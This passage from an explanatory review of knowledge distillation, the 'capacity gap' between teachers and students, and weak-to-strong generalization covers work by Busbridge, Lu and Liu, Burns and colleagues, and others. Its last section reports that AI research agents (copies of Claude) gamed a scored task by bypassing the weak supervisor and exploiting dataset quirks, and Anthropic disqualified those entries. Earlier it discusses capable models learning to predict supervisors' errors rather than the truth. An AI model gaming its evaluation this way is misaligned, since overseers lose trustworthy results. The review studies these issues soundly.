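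As an invented example, suppose the teacher is strong enough for the middle factor to be close to 1, $c_0$ is 2, and the last factor is 4. As the teacher's cross-entropy falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and then to 1.6, the student's falls from 3.14 to 3.00 and then rises to 3.16. For a larger student, with a last factor of 1, the same teachers give 2.66, 2.25 and 1.99, so the strongest teacher is best. The fitted formula predicted students' cross-entropy to within about 1%, including for some models stronger than those used in the fit.

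The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through $L_T$. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted students' results against their teachers' cross-entropy, the results for teachers of different sizes fell on one smooth curve. A large teacher with little training should therefore be as good as a small teacher with more training if their cross-entropies are equal. This would explain why Cho and Hariharan could help a student by shortening a large teacher's training or by choosing a smaller teacher.

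The result from Busbridge and colleagues doesn't explain why deep, narrow teachers produced much worse students on CIFAR-10 than a shallower, wider teacher of similar accuracy. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because teachers with similar accuracy can differ in cross-entropy. But Busbridge and colleagues used transformers of similar proportions, so they would not have seen an effect of the teacher's shape.

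They describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning capacity, by which they mean both the functions a network can represent and how well training finds them. In the formula, the relevant comparison is between $L_T$ and $\tilde L_S$. Because $\tilde L_S$ depends on the student's training data as well as its size, the best teacher for a given student changes if the student trains for longer. This definition also covers the optimisation failures that Stanton and colleagues found between identical networks, but it is so broad that almost any failure to match a teacher would count as a lack of capacity.

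In these experiments, improving the teacher beyond some point raised the student's cross-entropy. With a modest number of tokens, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training. With enough tokens, distillation matched ordinary training only if the teacher was optimal for that student, and otherwise gave a worse student. When training the teacher counted toward the budget, ordinary training gave the better student at every budget.

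### How a better teacher can hurt in a simple model

Busbridge and colleagues also prove that the effect can occur in kernel regression, where a model is a weighted sum of fixed functions. Let the true function be $f^\star=\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$, where the functions $\phi_i$ are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). The teacher can use the first m of them and the student only the first n. Each also has a limit on its overall size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The limit is T for the teacher and D for the student, with D no larger than T and T smaller than the size of the true function. With unlimited data, the best teacher is

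$$g^\star = C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\phi_i,\qquad C=\min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i^2}}\right)$$

The student copies the teacher's weights on the functions they share and shrinks them further if they exceed its own limit.

While m is below n, everything the teacher learns is also useful to the student. Once m passes n, the teacher adds functions that the student can't represent. To stay within its limit, the teacher eventually has to shrink its weights on the earlier functions as well. The student's error stays level until those weights fall below the student's own limit, and then it rises. (The published proof mixes up when the student's limit applies, but the formulas lead to the same conclusion.)

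For example, suppose the true function has four components, each with weight 1, that both size limits are 1, and that the student can represent only the first component. A teacher with the same restriction learns that component perfectly, and teacher and student both have an error of √3, or 1.73. A teacher with all four components can give each one a weight of only 0.5. The teacher's error drops to 1.00, but the student copies the weight of 0.5, and the student's error rises to 1.80.

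The student in this example matches the teacher perfectly on the one component it can represent. It does worse with the better teacher because that teacher is less accurate on that component. This is closer to Menon and colleagues' explanation, in which the quality of the teacher's probabilities matters, than to the idea that the student can't imitate the teacher. The proof depends on the teacher having a fixed budget to spread over everything it learns, and it is unclear whether large neural networks face a similar trade-off.

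Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on an artificial task. Each input contains a row of digits and a marker for one position. If the digit there is 0, the answer is the position, which is easy to learn. Otherwise the network has to find the same digit elsewhere in the row. As the teacher became wider, a student with 256 units per layer first improved and then got worse in both cross-entropy and accuracy. Giving a large teacher more training data had a similar effect, so size was not the only cause. No training example appeared twice, so the effect does not require a student to memorise its training data.

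### Twenty-four teachers for one student

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, using four model sizes and six amounts of training data from 10 to 300 billion tokens. They distilled each teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they combined the teacher's probabilities with the true next tokens and tried six weights on the teacher, from 0.2 to 1.0.

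The table shows results for the three largest teachers after 300 billion tokens. The gains are relative improvements over a student trained without a teacher, averaged over 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. That student answered 40.1% of questions correctly, so a gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 percentage points.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Gain, best weight for these benchmarks (%) | Gain, one weight for all measures (%) | Gain, teacher's probabilities only (%) |
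|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 43.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 3.8 billion | 45.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 8.0 billion | 46.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The student did better with any of the three teachers than without one, but it gained less from the strongest.

The size of the differences depends on the choice of weight. For the first column of gains, Lu and Liu picked the best of six weights using the same benchmarks they report, which inflates every figure. When they chose one weight per teacher for all their measures, including how well the student predicts text, the two larger teachers tied and the smallest was only 0.4 ahead. The last column involves no choice of weight and has the same order with wider gaps, so the order is not just a product of choosing weights.

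It could still be partly noise, as Lu and Liu do not report repeated runs. For each size, they trained two ordinary models on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds, one as a teacher and one as a baseline. Accuracy differs within these pairs by up to 0.7 percentage points, while the gap between 4.3% and 2.8% in the table amounts to only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The distilled students share a seed and data order with their baseline, which should reduce the noise somewhat. But the results for the largest teacher are also erratic. When trained only on that teacher's probabilities, the student gained 1.4% if the teacher had trained on 50 billion tokens, 3.9% at 80 billion and 1.2% at 300 billion.

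The order of the teachers changed when the student trained for longer, also on 300 billion tokens, with a weight of 0.2 on the teacher. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher then gave a gain of only 1.0%, compared with 3.4% and 3.1% for the two larger ones. We would expect this from Busbridge and colleagues' formula, since a student with more training should benefit from a stronger teacher, but the lower weight may also have contributed.

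Lu and Liu's results agree only partly with the claim that the teacher's cross-entropy is all that matters. Three of their teachers were about equally good at predicting text like their training data: the 1.7-billion model after 300 billion tokens, the 3.8-billion model after 50 billion and the 8.0-billion model after 30 billion. Their students improved by 3.3%, 3.0% and 3.2% on that kind of text, as the claim predicts. On other kinds of text, such as code and legal cases, the gains were 7.6%, 6.1% and 5.4%, so the smaller teachers with more training were better. (These gains are in perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy.)

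### Learning from written reasoning

In much recent distillation of language models, the student trains on text written by the teacher rather than on the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes step-by-step solutions, and the engineer keeps those that reach the right answer. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Yuetai Li, Xiang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared mathematics solutions written by a 3-billion-parameter teacher with those written by a 72-billion-parameter one, and short solutions with long ones. They concluded that the strongest teacher is not always best for a small student.

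Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments with the published data and code, and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the original experiments had mostly compared how much worse each teacher made the student. The students were recent models already trained extensively in mathematics.

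Yuetai Li and colleagues had proposed mixing solutions from both teachers as a remedy, but their settings gave the mixed data only a tenth as many training updates. With equal settings, training on the large teacher's solutions alone worked as well or better.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then used 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students, and looked for cases where the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost this advantage as the students grew. Among the tasks where distillation reliably helped, this pattern appeared in eight of eleven when they compared a small teacher with a large one, but in only two of ten when they compared short solutions with long ones. With teachers from another model family, Gemma 2, it appeared in one of five. They took these results as evidence that the capacity gap is not a consistent problem, although the pattern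 was common when they compared small and large teachers. Each test had only about 100 questions and most results come from single runs, so some of these cases could be due to chance. When they checked four tasks with three random seeds, no clear capacity gap remained.

They also advise choosing the stronger teacher when the difference between teachers is large. This advice rests mainly on two tasks, completing bracket sequences and sorting words, where the stronger teacher also solved more problems and so supplied more training data. On the bracket task, the large teacher solved 90 training problems and the small one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points.

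Across all 15 tasks, the large teacher's students scored slightly higher with all the available data (67.95% against 67.49%), and the small teacher's students scored higher with equal amounts of data (65.70% against 64.34%). An engineer would use all the data, so the advice is reasonable. But these results don't show that a small student learns more from each solution written by a stronger model.

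In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that distilling this way from a slightly higher-scoring teacher with 7 billion parameters erased nearly everything a 1.5-billion-parameter student had gained from earlier reinforcement learning. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project, similarly found that solutions from QwQ-32B produced better students than those from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on average.

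### Where the studies agree and clash

Most studies that compare several teachers find that the strongest teacher does not reliably produce the best student, and that the best choice of teacher depends on the student. They also suggest that larger students, or students with more training, can usually benefit more from a strong teacher. When they measure a drop in student performance from using too strong a teacher, it is often small and close to the noise.

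Results differ on whether longer distillation solves the problem. Beyer and colleagues' students kept improving for thousands of epochs, while Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training overtakes distillation once there is enough data. Busbridge and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference but don't know which one matters. One is that Beyer and colleagues reused a limited set of photographs many times, whereas the language models saw mostly new text. When photographs are blended, the original labels no longer fit, and a teacher can add information that ordinary training lacks by supplying a sensible target. A language model with plenty of new text already has a true next token for every position, so it needs a teacher less.

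In the clearest cases where distillation left a student worse off, it displaced something useful. In Busbridge and colleagues' long runs, the teacher's probabilities replaced true tokens from which the student would have learned more. In the mathematics and on-policy experiments, distillation overwrote abilities that the student already had. Lu and Liu kept some weight on the true tokens in most of their runs, and their strongest teachers still helped. Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet students are harder to fit into this pattern, since they also trained on the true labels and still fell below the baseline without distillation.

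## What the finding implies for weak supervisors of stronger models

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher was at least as capable as the student. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, also has to deal with students more capable than their teachers. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of which answers are better, which works as long as people can tell. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. The question is whether people, or weaker models they trust, can still train such a system.

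### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. They first fine-tuned the small model on true labels for a task, which means that they gave a model already trained on a large body of text some further training. The small model then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on true labels to find its ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model outperforms the small one that supervised it. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

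$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its score is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0. The measure is more sensitive when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and the same ceiling, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change the score by 0.5.

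The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Performance gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Recovers more |
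| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the gap in size is small | Recovers less |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

A reward model predicts which of several answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots. Of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to real alignment work, and students recovered the least on it.

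Two changes to the method helped on some tasks. The first added a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median score of the largest student with the weakest supervisor from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The second trained a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a teacher assistant as a similar intermediate step, but from a larger model to a smaller one. The chain helped on chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been the problem, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

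Stopping training early also helped, as it had for Cho and Hariharan. When a reward model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. It had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall came from learning the supervisor's mistakes, not from memorising examples. Stopping at the best moment added about 0.05 to the performance gap recovered on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks. However, Burns and colleagues found that moment by checking the student against true labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger system would not have. On the language tasks, choosing the moment with the weak labels gave only about a third of the gain.

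Students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, despite having more capacity and the same training objective. Burns and colleagues relate this to Stanton and colleagues' earlier finding that students matched their teachers poorly in ordinary distillation.

### From a less accurate teacher to a weak supervisor

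Cho and Hariharan found that student models often did better with a less accurate teacher. This might seem to suggest that a supervisor can be less capable than the system it trains, as long as it suits that system.

This inference goes too far, because even the less accurate teachers in these comparisons were at least as accurate as the student would have been without a teacher. The closest case to a weak supervisor is a teacher the same size as the student. The smallest CIFAR-10 student outperformed such a teacher, but the ImageNet student did slightly worse with one than without a teacher.

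The students also had the true labels throughout training. Early-stopped distillation uses only those labels at the end, which is impossible if nobody can produce them. The students started without pretraining, so they had to learn the whole task from the labels and the teacher.

A pretrained student may already have learned most of what it needs, so the supervisor may only have to bring it out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. On many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. They also found that fine-tuning a model on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from its internal activations. A linear classifier trained on those activations with true labels was 72% accurate before the fine-tuning and 78% accurate after it, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the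 full model on true labels.

Failing to copy the teacher also has a different effect when the teacher is the weaker model. Suppose a student answers 100 yes-or-no questions and disagrees with its teacher on ten of them. If the teacher got 96 right, at most four of those ten can be corrections and at least six must be new mistakes, so the student gets no more than 94. If the teacher got only 60 right, all ten could be corrections, and the student could get 70. The mismatch that Cho and Hariharan saw as a problem for a small student could therefore be an advantage for a strong student with a weak supervisor.

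Their finding removes the premise that a better teacher always gives a better student. Someone who rejected weak supervision on that ground alone would need another reason. But it doesn't follow that a weak supervisor is good enough, and some later work on distillation suggests otherwise. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best teacher for a student gets stronger as the student gets larger or trains for longer. If that carries over to systems beyond human ability, human supervisors would fall further behind the ideal teacher as those systems improve. Burns and colleagues likewise found that stronger supervisors recovered more of the performance gap on the language tasks and on chess.

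### Why a student can do better than its labels

The usual theoretical explanation is that a strong student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making errors elsewhere. Mistakes that vary between similar cases cancel out, but the student learns mistakes that similar cases share. Suppose the right answer to two equally common questions is 0, and the student treats the questions as the same, so it has to give both the same answer. If the supervisor answers 1 and −1, the student's best fit is the average, 0, which is correct. If the supervisor answers 1 to both, the student fits the labels perfectly and is wrong both times.

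With the symbols used earlier for Hara and Hino's model ($t_0$ for the truth, $t$ for the teacher or supervisor and $s$ for the student), some algebra gives:

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-t_0)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(t-t_0)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-t)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-t_0)(s-t)]$$

The student's error equals the supervisor's error, minus the misfit between student and supervisor, plus a term that depends on how the misfit relates to the student's own mistakes. For example, if the supervisor answers 2 and 0 with a mean squared error of 2, and the student answers 1 both times, the misfit is 1. The last term is zero because the student's answer is the average of the supervisor's, so the student's error is 1.

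*On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general result of this kind, in which the expected misfit between student and teacher determines the expected gap between their errors. It also concludes that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates an average over plausible teachers instead of mimicking its own. In one example, a sufficiently large student does this.

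Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model*, describe a related mechanism in linear regression. With limited training, a model learns the directions in which the data vary most and barely changes in the rest. A weak supervisor's labels contain noise left over from its own training, and a strong student filters out part of that noise. In their analysis, a model learns more directions as it trains longer, so it would make sense for a student to pick up more of its supervisor's noise late in training. This may be part of why stopping early helps. The filtering doesn't remove mistakes that the supervisor makes consistently.

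All of these explanations depend on the student fitting its labels imperfectly. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a performance gap recovered of 0. This suggests the effect should vanish for a large enough student with enough data. Such a student could learn to distinguish the questions its supervisor gets wrong, and copying the wrong answers would then fit the labels better than giving the right ones.

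Burns and colleagues' experiments only partly support this. The researchers also expect perfect imitation with unlimited data, but on the language tasks their larger students copied fewer mistakes and recovered more of the gap. The fine-tuning data were limited, and a student may need to be far larger than its supervisor before it can reproduce that supervisor's mistakes exactly. On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, which fits the argument, though there might also be other causes.

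Busbridge and colleagues' experiments with language models fit the argument better. Their students, which learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, could outperform a weaker teacher, but this advantage disappeared with enough distillation data. Their fitted scaling law doesn't describe the advantage, because it always predicts a higher cross-entropy for the student than for the teacher.

Lu and Liu also used teachers weaker than the student, but they trained the student on the true tokens as well. One teacher, which had 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens, answered 37.8% of benchmark questions correctly. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 40.1% without a teacher. Learning from this teacher, with 80% of the weight on the true tokens, raised that accuracy by 1.3%, or about half a percentage point, which a different random seed can also produce. The student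 also predicted text slightly less well, with perplexity 1.2% worse on text like its training data and 0.5% worse on other kinds.

Versions of the same small teacher trained on at least 50 billion tokens give firmer evidence. They improved the student's perplexity on other kinds of text by 1.6% to 4.4%, although each was worse at predicting such text than the student would have been without a teacher. The true tokens carried between 40% and 80% of the weight in these runs, so a weak teacher can add something to true data, but the runs don't test whether it can replace that data.

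### Do students learn their supervisors' mistakes?

Whether weak supervision works thus depends heavily on what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes. If people misjudge AI systems' answers in predictable ways, a capable system could learn to predict their judgements instead of the right answers. Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this in response to *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about alignment.

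One commenter defended the pessimist with a rough estimate from the graphs that Burns and colleagues had published for a language task. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it in about 90% of cases, and when it was wrong, in about 70%. The student's total error was therefore

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34$$

The commenter attributed 28 points to copying and the other 6 to the student's own limitations, which would make copying the main obstacle to better performance.

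The reply was that this calculation assumes a student that did not copy the supervisor would correctly answer every question the supervisor got wrong. Some questions are hard for both models, and the two would share many errors even if both were trained on true labels. For example, a supervisor and student of about the same size make very similar predictions, but the student would make most of the same mistakes even when trained on true labels.

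The reply is right that the 28 points do not measure copying. A better measure is how much worse the student does than the same model trained on true labels. If that model reached 80% accuracy, as in the earlier example, its error would be 20%, and weak supervision would account for a net 14 of the student's 34 points of error. The 80% figure is only illustrative, but even 14 points would be a large increase in error.

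The commenters also disagreed about experiments in which researchers had deliberately mislabelled images. The networks stayed fairly accurate while the correct label was the most common, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when one wrong label became equally common. The pessimist's side thought the important case was one the experiments left out, in which the wrong label is more common than the correct one. A human supervisor could produce such labels on any type of question that people usually get wrong.

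Burns and colleagues also found in initial experiments that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. Human errors could be easy to imitate for a system trained on large amounts of human writing. The students in the experiments had no comparable experience of their small supervisor models, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic.

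They also caution that their models had probably seen tasks like the test questions during pretraining, with answers written by people, whereas abilities beyond the human level would not appear in such data. To check whether this explains the whole effect, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise larger image models pretrained without class labels. The students still did significantly better than AlexNet.

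### Finding better methods

Researchers have since recovered much more of the gap between a weak and a strong model, at least with small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the supervisor was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on chat tasks. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results, at a cost of about $18,000.

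The copies could submit each idea to a server that returned its score. Computing the score requires true labels, so the search benefited from them, as did Burns and colleagues' choice of the best stopping point. Some copies also found ways around the problem. On mathematics tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, without using the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

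A developer supervising a system beyond human ability would have no such scores for the tasks that matter most. They would have to choose a method on tasks where people can still check the answers and then rely on it elsewhere, so it matters how well these methods transfer. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human researchers' result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. Anthropic also tried the best method on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, but it also notes that the automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with.
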